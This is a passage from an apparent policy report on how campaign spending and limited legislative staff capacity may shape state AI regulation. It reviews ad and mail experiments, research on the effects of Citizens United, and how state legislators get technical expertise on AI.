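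### Experiments in state legislative races

In October 2012, a Republican challenger for a state legislature let researchers choose at random which voters in the district would see his Facebook ads. They divided about 32,000 voters into 1,220 groups by age, sex and town, and the campaign showed ads to three-fifths of the groups. Nearly 15,000 Facebook users saw the ads, typically about three dozen times in a week. Pollsters then interviewed 2,984 voters without mentioning the ads until the end. Of those interviewed, 85 percent had never heard of the candidate, so his name recognition had plenty of room to grow. But voters in the targeted groups were no more likely than the others to know his name, like him or plan to vote for him. A gain in name recognition of more than about 1.8 points was unlikely, given the data.

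The ads may still have been worth buying, because they cost only about $200. At $10 a vote, a very good price, they would have won 20 votes among the roughly 20,000 people in the targeted groups. Detecting an effect that small would take an experiment with around 5 million voters, far more than live in any legislative district. The campaign also could not have bought many more votes at that price. It offered Facebook up to $150 a day, but the district had so few users that Facebook could sell it only about $40 worth.

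These were small, static ads on the side of the screen, and online advertising has changed a lot since 2012. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) studied a more recent campaign, in which a Democratic-leaning committee showed persuasive ads on Facebook and Instagram in randomly chosen Florida ZIP codes just before the 2018 elections. These ads also had very small effects on how people voted.

Mail and canvassing can do more in legislative races, but their effects fade. In one experiment reanalyzed by Kalla and Broockman, mailers sent months before a state legislative general election raised support by 3 points in phone polls soon afterward. The gain had disappeared by the end of the campaign, and mailers sent close to the election had no detectable effect even at first. In a competitive 2015 special election for the Washington legislature, where candidates and outside groups spent nearly $2 million,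 Working America's canvassing raised support by about 6 points. After the election, the estimate was about 2 points and no longer distinguishable from zero. Both races had party labels. In Philadelphia's Democratic primary for mayor the same year, the gain from canvassing was 11 points after a week and 9 in the last week of the campaign, although the second estimate is too imprecise to rule out a complete fade.

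The effect of advertising also depends on whether the candidate is an incumbent or a challenger. Alan Gerber ran five experiments with campaign mail in two states. According to J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomized trials, the spending did little for incumbents but helped challengers. This makes sense if advertising works by introducing voters to candidates they don't know.

Researchers have published few experiments in state legislative races, and most are more than ten years old. Those with the clearest results tested messages from a single candidate or group, whereas a super PAC may pay for mail, streaming ads and text messages for months. Kalla and Broockman acknowledge that many contacts, each with an effect too small to detect, could add up to a meaningful total.

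### What a vote costs

The county comparisons imply that television advertising costs about $365 per additional vote in presidential races, $200 in Senate races and $125 in races for governor. No equivalent figure exists for legislative primaries, but the mail experiments allow a rough calculation.

Suppose a committee sends five mailers to each person on its list, at a total cost of $4 per person for design, printing and postage. Each race has two candidates, so every vote gained is a vote the opponent loses. The mail doesn't affect who turns out, and its effect lasts until election day. In the primary, for an open safe seat, the committee mails 60,000 people and half of them vote. In the general election, it mails 120,000 people and 80 percent vote. For simplicity, only people on the list vote. The mail's effect is 1.4 points in the primary, the result of the mail experiment in a primary,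 and 0.13 points in the general election, the average Kalla and Broockman found for general elections.

| | Primary | General election |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the mail | $240,000 | $480,000 |
| Votes cast | 30,000 | 96,000 |
| Gain in vote share | 1.4 points | 0.13 points |
| Votes gained | 420 | 125 |
| Cost per vote gained | $571 | about $3,850 |
| Change in the margin between candidates | 2.8 points | 0.26 points |

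A vote costs almost seven times as much in the general election as in the primary. The gap is wider for vote share, which decides who wins. A dollar shifts more than 20 times as much of the vote in the primary, partly because fewer people vote. In Grossman and Helpman's formula, a concession becomes cheaper in the same proportion, but informed voters switch candidates more readily in a primary, which cancels some of the difference.

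The cost per vote is very uncertain. The confidence interval for the mail experiment implies a range of about $370 to $1,290 in the primary. The 4.5-point average for all kinds of contact would lower the cost to about $180. In the general election, the most favorable estimate gives about $910 per vote, and there is no upper limit because the true effect may be zero.

Even by the primary figures, changing who wins a seat is expensive. A committee with $10 million, the size of California Leads, could pay for this mail in 41 primaries. If the favored candidate's margin without the mail were equally likely to fall anywhere between a 40-point loss and a 40-point win, the extra 2.8 points would change the winner in 3.5 percent of them, or one or two seats, at about $7 million each. If the committee could pick only races that would otherwise end within 10 points either way, it would change the winner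 in 14 percent of them, at about $1.7 million per seat. Few states would have close to 41 primaries that close in one year, so the committee would soon end up backing likely winners or spending more in each close race.

### Spending more, and spending against an opponent

How much the extra money achieves depends on how quickly returns diminish as spending rises. For television, they seem to diminish slowly. The county comparisons showed little sign of diminishing returns except at very high levels of advertising, and Spenkuch and Toniatti also found roughly constant returns. But those results come from large electorates, while a legislative primary has a few tens of thousands of voters, and the fifteenth mailer to the same household is unlikely to do as much as the first.

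Suppose that each further round of five mailers in the example has 60 percent of the effect of the round before. The second $240,000 then gains 252 votes instead of 420, and the fourth gains only 91. However much the committee spends, it can never gain more than 1,050 votes, which would change the margin by 7 points. Now suppose that the opponent's supporters pay for one round of equally effective mail, and that the two effects simply subtract:

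| Committee's spending | Net votes if the other side spends nothing | Cost per net vote | Net votes if the other side spends $240,000 | Cost per net vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $240,000 | 420 | $571 | 0 | – |
| $480,000 | 672 | $714 | 252 | $1,905 |
| $720,000 | 823 | $875 | 403 | $1,786 |
| $960,000 | 914 | $1,050 | 494 | $1,944 |

Defenders who spend a quarter as much as a committee with $960,000 take back almost half of its gain. The 60 percent figure is only an illustration, but any decline in returns favors the side that has spent less. If returns were constant, as they roughly are for television advertising, the same spending would take back only a quarter of the gain. In either case, industry money has the most effect in a race the other side has overlooked. Supporters of AI regulation can reduce that effect without matching the industry's total budget, but they need to spend in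 the same primaries.

This also affects the threats that Chamon and Kaplan describe. Kalla and Broockman suggest that interest groups may find it easier to threaten officeholders in primaries than in general elections, and the cost figures support this. But a threat still requires someone to run against the incumbent. According to Rogers, fewer than 15 percent of state legislative incumbents face a challenger from their own party, and more than 98 percent win their primaries. The high win rate could mean that incumbents are safe enough to ignore threats, or that they stay safe by not provoking groups that could fund a challenger.

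Advertising is likely to have its largest effect in primaries for open seats. About 20 percent of incumbents don't run again, and few voters know the candidates competing for the nomination to replace them, who often have no party label to distinguish them.

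## What changed when states had to allow corporate election spending

A mail experiment can measure how many votes a few leaflets win in one primary, but not how a legislature and its laws change once every company may spend as much as it likes. Comparing states that ban corporate election spending with states that allow it doesn't reliably measure this either, because states choose their own bans, and those that want one probably differ from the rest in other ways that affect their politics.

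In January 2010, 23 states banned independent expenditures by corporations, unions or both. The Supreme Court's *Citizens United* ruling that month made those bans unenforceable. Most of the 23 states changed their rules before the November elections, but Montana kept its ban until the Court struck it down in June 2012. The other 27 states had no such ban. The two groups still differed, since one had chosen to adopt bans, but no state chose when its ban would end. Researchers can therefore treat the ruling as a natural experiment and compare how the two groups changed afterward.

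### Two ways of comparing the states

Most of these studies use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in the affected states with the change in the unaffected ones. Suppose Republicans hold 48 percent of legislative seats in the affected states before the ruling and 58 percent afterward, while their share in the other states rises from 50 to 55 percent. Their share rose 10 points in the affected states and 5 points in the others, so the estimated effect of the ruling is the difference, 5 points.

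This removes the effect of anything that helped Republicans equally everywhere, which is important because 2010 was a landslide year for them. Anything else that helped them more in the affected states would still be counted as part of the ruling's effect. The method assumes that both groups of states would have changed by the same amount without the ruling. Nobody can observe that, but researchers can check whether the groups moved together before 2010.

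If they did not, a synthetic control may work better. It is a weighted average of unaffected states, with weights chosen so that the average follows the affected state's path before the event. These invented corporate tax rates, in percent, show how the two methods can disagree:

| | 2000 | 2009 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State that had a ban | 8.5 | 7.9 | 7.3 |
| Unaffected state A | 9.0 | 8.2 | 7.8 |
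| Unaffected state B | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Plain average of A and B | 8.0 | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| Synthetic control (three-quarters A, one-quarter B) | 8.5 | 7.9 | 7.6 |

Between 2009 and 2016, the state that had a ban cut its rate by 0.6 points and the plain average fell by 0.2, so difference-in-differences gives an effect of −0.4 points. But this state was already cutting its rate faster than the average before 2010. The synthetic control matches the state's earlier path exactly and reaches 7.6 percent in 2016, which reduces the estimated effect to −0.3 points, or about 4 percent of the rate. However, this method requires researchers to make more choices about what to match, and a combination of states that fits well before the event may not keep fitting afterward.

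Both methods compare legal rules instead of dollars spent, so the estimates would also include any influence companies gained after 2010 merely because legislators knew companies could now spend.

### More money, and more of it from companies

Spending rose faster in states where bans had ended. *Campaign Finance Regulations and Public Policy* (Gilens, Patterson and Haines, 2021) compared the 2006 and 2008 elections with those of 2012 to 2016 in 15 states whose reporting rules had stayed consistent. Independent expenditures grew by 127 percent in the states that had dropped bans and by 48 percent in the others. If spending in the affected states would otherwise have grown by 48 percent, the ruling made it about 50 percent higher than it would have been. *Citizens United, States Divided* (Spencer and Wood, 2014) had found a similar difference in growth from 2006 to 2010.

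In the affected states, corporations' share of all corporate and union independent expenditures also rose from 44 percent to 68 percent, slightly above the 62 percent in states that had never had bans. These shares are approximate because donors can hide their identities by giving through nonprofits (Fordham 2025, *Citizens United and the Decline of US Democracy*).

Outside spending in 2010 was small by the standards of 2026. In North Carolina, outside groups spent $2.6 million on that year's state elections, nearly 92 percent of it for Republicans, according to Klumpp, Mialon and Williams (2012), in *Money Talks*. Groups connected with Art Pope, the head of a discount-store company, accounted for 72 percent of the total. Republicans won 20 of the 27 races these groups targeted and took both chambers for the first time since 1870. This record probably overstates the effect of the spending,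 because spenders often back candidates who would have won anyway, as many Republicans would have in 2010.

### Republican gains in state legislatures

To get around this problem, Klumpp and colleagues analyzed 31,080 state legislative races from 2000 to 2010, including those in which outside groups spent nothing. The ruling raised a Republican candidate's chance of winning by about 2 percentage points. The number of candidates and the direct contributions to them did not change measurably, so the economists attributed the effect to independent expenditures. In the published version, *The Business of American Democracy* (2016), their estimate for state house races is about 4 points overall and 10 or more in several states.

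Abdul-Razzak, Prato and Wolton (2020), in *After Citizens United*, also found that Republicans gained and that legislatures became more conservative. Their earlier summary in The Monkey Cage, *How Citizens United gave Republicans a bonanza of seats* (2017), put the average gain at 5 points in seats and 3 to 4 points in votes. The gain in seats reached as much as 12 points where unions were weak and corporations strong, but they detected no effect where unions were relatively strong and corporations relatively weak. This is some of the better evidence that money caused the change, because a nationwide swing to Republicans would not obviously stop where unions could match corporate spending. It isn't conclusive, since states with weak unions may have been moving toward Republicans for other reasons.

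According to Gilens and colleagues, a 2019 study by Anna Harvey and Taylor Mattia used the same ruling and also found Republican gains, along with greater conservatism among Republican legislators. This agreement adds limited confidence because all three teams studied the same ruling in essentially the same states. If the 2010 landslide was larger in those states for some unrelated reason, all three results contain the same error.

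The 1976 *Buckley* decision ended limits on campaign spending in 26 states, and *Is Campaign Spending a Cause or an Effect?* (Harvey, 2019) found that Republicans gained in those states too. But those limits applied to campaign spending in general, so the finding is stronger evidence that lifting limits favors Republicans than it is for any claim about companies.

The size of the gains is less plausible than their direction. A rise of 3 to 4 points in the average Republican vote is far more than the 0.13 points that Kalla and Broockman found for campaign contact late in a general election, even though the average includes many races in which outside groups spent little or nothing. Balles (2024), in *The Impact of Citizens United*, found an even larger Republican gain of 7 to 11 points in governors' races between 2000 and 2020.

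Advertising alone probably can't explain a gain of that size. In states that had banned only corporate spending, Balles estimates that each television market received about 2,170 more Republican ads and 1,440 more Democratic ones. Based on the county comparisons of advertising in governors' races, that net advantage of about 730 ads is worth about 0.6 points. Before 2010, the Republican vote in the affected states had been falling relative to the other states. Balles infers that the true effect may be larger than the estimate, but part of the gain could equally have been a recovery that would have happened anyway.

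New district maps may account for some of the later gains in legislatures. States redrew their districts after the 2010 census, and the winners of the 2010 elections often controlled the process. *Money Talks* covers no election after 2010, so redistricting can't explain its 2-point estimate but could have enlarged the effect in later years. *Did Citizens United Cause Democratic Backsliding?* (2024), a preprint that uses the same comparison of states, concludes that the ruling made state elections less free and fair, largely because it tipped several close contests to Republicans just before the redrawing. If so, a modest amount of spending just before redistricting had effects that lasted long after the election.

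### Taxes and lawsuits

Having more Republican legislators does not necessarily lead to laws that companies prefer, so Gilens and colleagues examined five policies directly, using synthetic controls for 2000 to 2016. They expected the ruling to have the most effect on the top corporate income tax rate, since every profitable company gains from a lower one. They expected a somewhat weaker effect on the rules for civil lawsuits, such as caps on damages, which most industries want but law firms don't. Companies as a whole have little at stake in eminent domain, the government's power to take private property for public use, and even less in abortion and gun laws.

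The results mostly fit these expectations. The ruling lowered corporate tax rates by about 4 percent, so a 7 percent rate would have fallen to roughly 6.7 percent. In the eight states that had banned only corporate spending, the reduction was about 8 percent. Lawsuit rules also became more favorable to business, by a similar amount whether or not the state had banned union spending too. The other three policies showed no significant change.

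If the ruling had worked only by electing more Republicans, abortion and gun laws should also have become more conservative. The lack of a clear shift suggests that companies also influenced legislators who would have held their seats anyway. This evidence is fairly weak, because abortion laws did move in a conservative direction, and the estimate is too imprecise to tell whether that was more than chance.

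Gilens and his co-authors also considered whether the spending was large enough to produce these results. Corporate and union independent expenditures equaled only about a fifth of what candidates for legislature and governor raised. They argue that companies don't need to spend enormous sums if officeholders know the companies are well informed and could spend more when their interests are at risk. This is close to Chamon and Kaplan's theory of threats, in which an industry's spending is a poor guide to its influence. But the study doesn't test this explanation against others, such as a more Republican legislature paying more attention to lobbyists.

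Akey, Babina and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Money in Politics on Labor and Capital*, found that income from both capital and labor rose in the affected states relative to the others. They attribute this to more political competition and to policies that benefited a broad range of people. In another version of the paper, they report that political turnover rose, regulatory burdens fell, and the economic effects were stronger among younger firms and those that had not been politically active. On this account, independent spending gave newcomers a way to challenge well-connected companies. An industry opposed to new rules would still welcome lighter regulation, even if workers also gained from it.

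### Why some studies found little or nothing

The tax result has faced the most direct challenge. In *Corporate Political Spending and State Tax Policy*, Slattery, Tazhitdinova and Robinson (2022) applied difference-in-differences to the same ruling, using data up to 2020. They found no statistically significant effect on corporate, personal or sales tax rates, on tax revenue, or on the large tax breaks states offer individual firms. They argue that their method is more robust because synthetic controls leave too much to the researcher's judgment.

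Part of the disagreement comes from how the two teams measured tax changes. Gilens and colleagues used absolute levels, which were not moving in parallel in the affected and unaffected states before 2010. Slattery and colleagues used percentage changes, which did move in parallel. They consider percentages more natural because low-tax states tend to stay low-tax and high-tax states high-tax.

But Slattery and colleagues' best estimate for the corporate rate is a 5 percent reduction, slightly larger than the 4 percent they dispute. Their margin of error includes zero, and for most tax rates they can rule out only reductions of more than 10 to 20 percent. In the version published a year later, *Corporate Political Spending and State Tax Policy* (2023), they accept that their results allow for a moderate effect on corporate tax rates and revenues. The findings do conflict for states that had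 banned only corporate spending. Gilens and colleagues found their largest tax cut there, while Slattery and colleagues report a more precise estimate of no effect.

Slattery and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why taxes may not have changed. The companies with the most influence may be multinationals that already avoid most state tax. Or the bans may never have limited corporate influence much, because companies could always lobby, give to politicians' favorite charities or rely on their executives' personal donations.

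Earlier studies of state bans also found little effect. *The (Non-)Effects of Campaign Finance Spending Bans on Macro Political Outcomes* (La Raja and Schaffner, 2012) covered 49 states from 1935 to 2009, 20 of which introduced bans on corporate spending during that time. The bans had little or no effect on the party balance, how often incumbents won re-election, or the share of state taxes that corporations paid. *Assessing the Potential Effects of Citizens United* (Werner and Coleman, 2012) covered 1977 to 2006 and found minimal effects on the strength of left-leaning parties in government, minimum wages, and income inequality.

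The states in these studies decided for themselves whether and when to ban spending, a problem that *Citizens United* removed. A state might adopt a ban just as corporate influence was growing, which would make the ban look useless. In La Raja and Schaffner's data, every state that banned corporate spending also banned corporate contributions to candidates, so they could not study a spending ban on its own. The 2010 ruling ended the spending bans but left the contribution bans in place.

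The choice of outcomes probably also explains some of the difference. Income inequality depends on so many things that an effect of campaign finance law would be hard to find even if it existed, whereas legislators set tax rates themselves. Abdul-Razzak and colleagues found no policy effect when they studied state transfers to local governments. Gilens and colleagues reply that companies have no common position on such transfers, since the same spending can bring one industry a road contract and another a higher tax bill.

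The older studies count against the strongest version of the threat theory. About half the states allowed corporate independent expenditures throughout most of the period Werner and Coleman studied, so companies there could have threatened legislators for decades. If they did, the threats had little detectable effect on the outcomes the researchers measured. But super PACs did not exist yet, and few companies had given legislators reason to expect a multimillion-dollar campaign against them.

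### How well the results fit AI laws

California and Illinois, two of the three states with frontier AI laws, had no bans for *Citizens United* to strike down. Companies could already spend independently on state races there before 2010, so both states are in the comparison group in these studies. California now also has an industry with a great deal of money and a reason to spend it on elections. The research measures the effect of lifting a ban, so it can't directly predict the effect of such an industry arriving in a state that never had a ban.

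The clearest effect in the research is also partisan, and it would help companies that want lower taxes more than companies that oppose AI rules. Suppose spending replaces six Democrats with six Republicans in a legislature with 120 members, like California's, a shift of 5 percent of the seats. A bill supported by 95 percent of Democrats and 5 percent of Republicans would lose between five and six votes. A bill supported by 70 percent of Democrats and 50 percent of Republicans, which is closer to an issue that divides both parties, would lose about one. Abdul-Razzak and colleagues found that the ruling's effects depended on how closely business was aligned with the Republican party, and technology companies that spend in Democratic primaries do not fit that pattern.

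A count of Republican seats also cannot show what corporate spending might achieve in a safe seat. If a super PAC helps one Democrat defeat another who would have voted for stricter AI rules, the party balance stays the same, so the election studies would show no effect even if this happened in 20 districts. The policy studies could in principle detect the consequences, but none of them examined regulation of a single technology.

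Business has an advantage on taxes and lawsuit rules because few well-funded groups oppose it there. Law firms lose from limits on lawsuits, but Gilens and colleagues calculate that they account for only about 1 percent of corporate independent expenditures. On AI, by contrast, Anthropic funds groups that want more oversight, while other developers and investors fund their opponents. Eminent domain also divides business, because builders can gain from it while other industries gain nothing or lose, and the ruling had no detectable effect there. The comparison is imperfect because AI developers care far more about AI law than most companies care about eminent domain.

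Antitakeover statutes, which protect company managers against hostile takeovers, may be a closer match. They are technical, few voters have heard of them, and they are worth a lot to a small number of executives. Werner and Coleman found in a 2015 study, cited by Gilens and colleagues, that states with bans on independent expenditures were less likely to have these statutes. This is only a correlation, from the years when states still chose whether to have a ban, but it suggests that broad measures such as inequality or the minimum wage could miss the obscure statutes that a few companies have the most reason to spend on.

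## Who supplies state legislators with technical expertise

Frontier AI laws, like antitakeover statutes, are technical, and few legislators can write or judge one without help. In legislatures that don't employ specialists, members have to rely on outsiders, and companies can afford to offer more help than most. This is a common reason to expect industry to do well in the states. The staff shortage is easy to document, but finding out who makes up for it is much harder.

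### Staff, pay and time

In 2021, more than 33,000 people worked for the legislatures of the states, territories and District of Columbia, according to NCSL's staff census. The total peaked in 1996 and has declined since. New York, California and Pennsylvania employed almost a quarter of the 2021 staff, while Wyoming had fewer than 100 even during its session. The table compares Wyoming and Congress with three states that have frontier AI laws. It combines the census with salaries compiled by the Maryland General Assembly Compensation Commission (2025) and session dates from NCSL's *2026 Legislative Session Calendar* (2026).

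| | California | New York | Illinois | Wyoming | Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 120 | 213 | 177 | 93 | 535 |
| Pay, 2024 | $128,215 | $142,000 | $89,250 | $150 a day | $174,000 |
| Staff, about 2021 | 2,000–3,000 | 2,000–3,000 | 1,000–2,000 | Under 100 | About 15,000 |
| Regular session, 2026 | January 5 to August 31 | All year | All year | February 9 to March 11 | All year |

Wyoming's legislators had about a month to deal with bills on every subject, and most need another job. Montana, Nevada, North Dakota and Texas held no regular session in 2026.

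NCSL's *Full- and Part-Time Legislatures* (2021) classifies ten legislatures as full-time, including those of California, New York and Illinois, 26 as hybrid and 14 as part-time. Members of part-time legislatures still spend the equivalent of 57 percent of a full-time job on legislative work, including campaigning and helping constituents. Their average salary was $21,217 in 2024, compared with $89,608 in full-time legislatures, according to NCSL (2024). The advocacy group State Innovation Exchange calculated in *The State of State Legislatures* that part-time legislatures have 1.7 staff per member, hybrid ones 4.6 and full-time ones 7.9.

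### How the Squire index measures capacity

Political scientists often combine pay, staff and time into a single score, the Squire index. Squire (2023), in *A Squire Index Update*, divides a legislature's pay, staff per member and days in session by the same figures for Congress, then averages the three results. A score of 1 means equality with Congress.

California had the highest score in 2021, at 0.732. Its legislators earned $114,877, or 0.66 of a member of Congress's pay. The published scores imply about 0.70 for staff per member and 0.83 for days in session, and the three figures average 0.73. New York scored 0.699 and Wyoming 0.071. The median state scored 0.235 overall but only 0.10 for staff, so a typical state legislator has about a tenth of the staff that a member of Congress has.

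Illinois scored 0.331 on the index, and its staff component works out to about 0.18, a quarter of California's. Yet Illinois requires independent audits of large developers, a requirement California dropped. One state is limited evidence of what the index can predict, but a legislature evidently doesn't need as much staff support as California's to pass a strict law, particularly when it can start from California's text.

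Days in session is the least reliable part of the index. Squire averaged 2019 and 2020, and some legislatures stayed formally open longer than usual during the pandemic. Ohio scored 0.641 on the full index but 0.244 on pay and staff alone. Squire prefers to include session length because time to develop policy adds to a legislature's capacity. For technical expertise, though, the pay and staff score is probably the better guide, since a longer session doesn't bring in anyone who understands model evaluations.

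States' scores rarely change much. The 2021 scores had a correlation of 0.83 with the 1979 scores, so most states that were short of staff for their first AI bills will be short of staff for the next ones.

According to Squire's review of recent research, legislatures with higher scores introduce more bills on scientific issues and tend to adopt more complex regulation. The finding on complexity comes from a study of rules protecting people with dementia in assisted living. It may well apply to AI, but the study did not measure how legislatures handle computing thresholds.

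### Experts inside the legislature

A legislature can have a large staff and no one who works on technology. NCSL's census counts permanent, session-only and partisan employees separately but does not count specialists by subject, so there is no comparable national figure for technology staff.

Much of legislative staff's work has little to do with policy. In Colorado, the office of the secretary of the Senate has funding for the equivalent of 16.1 full-time staff in fiscal year 2025–26, including sergeants-at-arms and people who handle printed bills. The Senate's majority caucus has funding for 13.4 and the minority for 8.2, according to Colorado Legislative Council Staff. These caucus employees serve 35 senators on every subject from water to prisons. Colorado also has nonpartisan research and drafting offices, so senators have more help than these figures suggest.

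Drafting offices turn legislators' ideas into legal text. The legislative directory publisher GovBuddy (2026) describes two of them, California's Legislative Counsel and New York's Bill Drafting Commission. Their lawyers can write a definition of a frontier model that fits the rest of the state's code, but a legislator usually has to ask someone else whether 10^26 operations is a sensible threshold.

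Science fellowships bring a few people with technical training into state legislatures. The California Council on Science and Technology, a nonprofit, places scientists and engineers with doctorates in legislative offices for a year. New Jersey has a similar program at Rutgers University. Unlike a company's expert witness, fellows work for the legislature during their placements. But they usually leave after a year, and a biologist or a civil engineer may know little more about AI than the members do.

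Some legislators have technical expertise themselves. The New Jersey State Policy Lab (2024) reports that state legislators with a scientific or technical education often champion policies informed by evidence and that colleagues trust them as sources. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, has a master's degree in computer science. The state pays nothing extra for such legislators' expertise but can lose it at the next election.

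### What Congress has that states lack

Congress also gave up some of its technical expertise in 1995, when it closed the Office of Technology Assessment, which had about 140 permanent staff and wrote detailed studies of new technologies for both chambers. The House has about as many staff as it had 30 years ago.

Congress still has two large research services. The Congressional Research Service has roughly 600 employees and answers members' questions in confidence. The Government Accountability Office employs more than 3,000 people and has had a science and technology team since 2019. A member of Congress with a question about securing model weights can therefore ask a public employee whose job doesn't depend on AI companies. California has its own research offices, but a Wyoming legislator depends on a small central staff, state agencies and the National Conference of State Legislatures,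 which provides research to all the states.

Members of Congress have to cover defense, foreign policy and a vast federal budget as well as AI, so their advantage over state legislators on any one subject is smaller than staff totals suggest. They still have a large advantage over legislators in most states. California legislators have about 70 percent as many staff each as members of Congress, whose main advantage over them is in specialized research.

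### Legislators who share their expertise

States that can each afford only a little expertise can pool it. By October 2024, more than 200 lawmakers from over 45 states had joined the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group, chaired by Connecticut state senator James Maroney. The Future of Privacy Forum (2024), a think tank, organized the group's meetings, some with outside experts and others only for lawmakers and staff. In *Why now is the time to act on US state AI legislation*, an open letter published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, members announced plans to release draft model bills for 2025 and collect comments on them. Such bills would give legislators an alternative to model bills written by lobbyists.

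The group had indirect corporate funding, because the Future of Privacy Forum gets more than 90 percent of its money from the private sector. Yet the forum's critics in early 2025 opposed state AI legislation, and some associated it with European-style regulation. The forum replied that it was neutral and that lawmakers set the agenda, but it withdrew in February 2025 to protect its reputation. It also pointed out that Giovanni Capriglione, a Texas representative on the steering committee, had written his own AI bill with the conservative Texas Public Policy Foundation.

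Other groups now do similar work. Princeton CITP's *The State AI Policy Forum* describes a Princeton University forum for state lawmakers and staff, with a steering committee of legislators that chooses the topics and an advisory council of academics. Future Caucus announced a smaller task force in *Twelve Young Lawmakers Join Forces to Shape State AI Policy*, citing many state legislators' lack of access to deep technical expertise as one reason. Connecticut's legislature has an AI working group, which first met around the beginning of September 2026, according to Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Connecticut's AI Working Group Holds Inaugural Meeting* (2026).

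Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* (2026) reports that Democratic legislators also have a private Signal group chat, "Frontier AI Legislators," where they share and adjust bill language and compare notes on industry lobbying. If a company tells a New York legislator that a reporting duty is unworkable, that legislator can ask colleagues in other states whether they have heard the same objection and whether it turned out to be true. A larger staff in one state might not be able to provide that information.

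Sharing text also has a drawback for supporters of regulation. If five states consider nearly the same bill, a flaw that opponents find in one state can damage it in all five. In the earlier five-state example, the industry had a 0.30 chance of blocking a rule everywhere when the correlation between states was 0.25. If sharing raised that correlation to 0.5, it would also have to lower the industry's chance of winning in each state from 0.7 to about 0.55 to keep the overall chance at 0.30. Better drafting and advance warning of lobbyists' arguments might achieve that, but it is a large reduction.

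### Whom legislators listen to

Surveys of legislators on AI are few and small. *Regulating AI*, a 2026 study of reports by state AI committees, explains that state officials are difficult to recruit for interviews, so their personal views remain unknown.

The most direct survey evidence predates ChatGPT. In December 2021, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff invited 7,355 state legislators to take an online survey about AI, which they report in *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026). Only 129 offices in 44 states took part, a response rate of about 2 percent. The sample had somewhat more Republicans than the full population but was otherwise fairly similar, including in the average Squire score of members' states. People who answer a survey about AI may be unusually interested in the subject.

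Legislators in the survey ranked seven sources, including companies, advocacy groups, academics and the federal government, by how important they were to listen to on AI policy. Republicans ranked private companies one standard deviation higher than Democrats did, the largest difference between the parties. Each party, on average, ranked academics second on ethical and social questions and third on security and economic competitiveness.

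Republicans were also about 31 percentage points less likely to support increasing the government's own AI capacity and expertise. A proposal to hire technical staff may therefore divide legislators by party, much as a proposal to regulate would.

Legislators' survey answers about academics matter little if academics don't testify. In 2021, Colorado considered a bill to regulate insurers' use of AI. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two individual insurance agents testified against it or asked for major changes, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics testified, and the bill passed on a party-line vote. A year later, six academics testified on a facial recognition bill, and all of them favored restricting the technology. That bill won some Republican votes, including from vocal opponents of the insurance bill. Jacobson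 and colleagues suggest that the academics may help explain the difference. This is plausible, but the bills also differed in subject and in the industries opposing them.

The same study gives an example of an industry helping to make the case for regulating AI that threatened its business. In 2019, Idaho legislators considered a bill to open courts' pretrial risk assessment tools to public inspection. These tools could help replace cash bail, and the head of the American Bail Coalition, a trade group, spoke strongly in favor of the bill. He criticized "black box technology" and the use of trade secrets to shield it. The final law required transparency but dropped an earlier requirement to show that the tools were free of bias.

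Technical knowledge may also matter less than legislators' rankings suggest. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) tested how state legislators responded to different ways of presenting AI policy, and found that stories about its effects were as persuasive as expert information. AI companies have far more engineers than any advocacy group, but this finding suggests that an advocate with a good account of someone harmed by AI can compete for attention. Winning attention at the start of a debate does not give the advocate control over the final wording, though, and engineers are most useful in drafting that wording.

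Since 2022, legislators have also been able to consult AI systems. Kansas lawmakers from both parties use chatbots to summarize bills before hearings and votes and to learn about unfamiliar issues, according to interviews published by KMUW (2026), a Kansas radio station. One of them, Representative Nick Hoheisel, pastes in bill language to find out which other states have the same text in their laws. He said in The Lawrence Times' *Some Kansas lawmakers use AI chatbots in the Statehouse* (2026) that chatbots have also given him false information, especially about court cases.

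Most of the 40 Ohio legislators who answered a March 2026 poll used AI in their work, but they disagreed about whether the federal government or the states should regulate it, according to Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026). Among Democrats, 73 percent preferred federal regulation and 7 percent preferred state regulation. Among Republicans, 40 percent preferred state regulation and 28 percent preferred federal. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans, in which each Democrat would account for almost 7 percentage points of the Democratic results.

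Federal policymakers also turn to AI, even though Congress has its own research services. In a survey of 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff described in Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026), 27 percent named AI as something that informs their view of a topic, up from 17 percent in 2025. The figures for experts and web searches were about the same. For a legislator with no aide, a chatbot may be better than no summary. It is also made by the industry that an AI bill would regulate, although the problem Hoheisel described was false answers, not slanted ones.

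### Tracing bills to the people who wrote them

Legislators may not remember, or may not want to admit, where a bill came from, so its text can be better evidence. Researchers typically use software to look for passages that a bill shares with a model bill or another state's law. They then set a minimum amount of overlap and check some of the matches by hand.

Comparing the text of bills to find copied model legislation can produce false matches and miss real ones. Unrelated bills often contain the same standard clauses, such as those on what happens if a court strikes down part of the law. A legislator who rewords a model bill escapes detection. Two matching bills may both come from a third document, and even a true match doesn't show who wrote the original.

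A high text-match score can also hide an important omission. Suppose a legislator copies all of a 3,000-word model bill except a 150-word section on audits. The match is 100 percent if measured as the share of the new bill that comes from the model bill, and 95 percent if measured as the share of the model bill that was copied. Either score would mark the two bills as nearly identical, although companies may have cared most about the missing section.

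In *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (2014), Alexander Hertel-Fernandez used text comparison to study the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which brings conservative state legislators together with companies and distributes model bills. He drew on leaked ALEC records and publicly available legislation. Legislators relied more on ALEC's bills when they and their legislatures had less capacity to develop policy themselves, and when their views were closer to ALEC's. In his account, business groups provide a kind of private staff to legislators who have too little public staff.

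The ALEC study is the best-known evidence that thin staffing helps industry, but it covers a single conservative organization, so it can't show whether short-staffed legislators with different views would have turned to labor unions or environmental groups in the same way. Several of the legislatures with the lowest Squire scores, including those of Wyoming, North Dakota and Utah, are also strongly Republican, which makes it hard to separate the effect of capacity from that of ideology.

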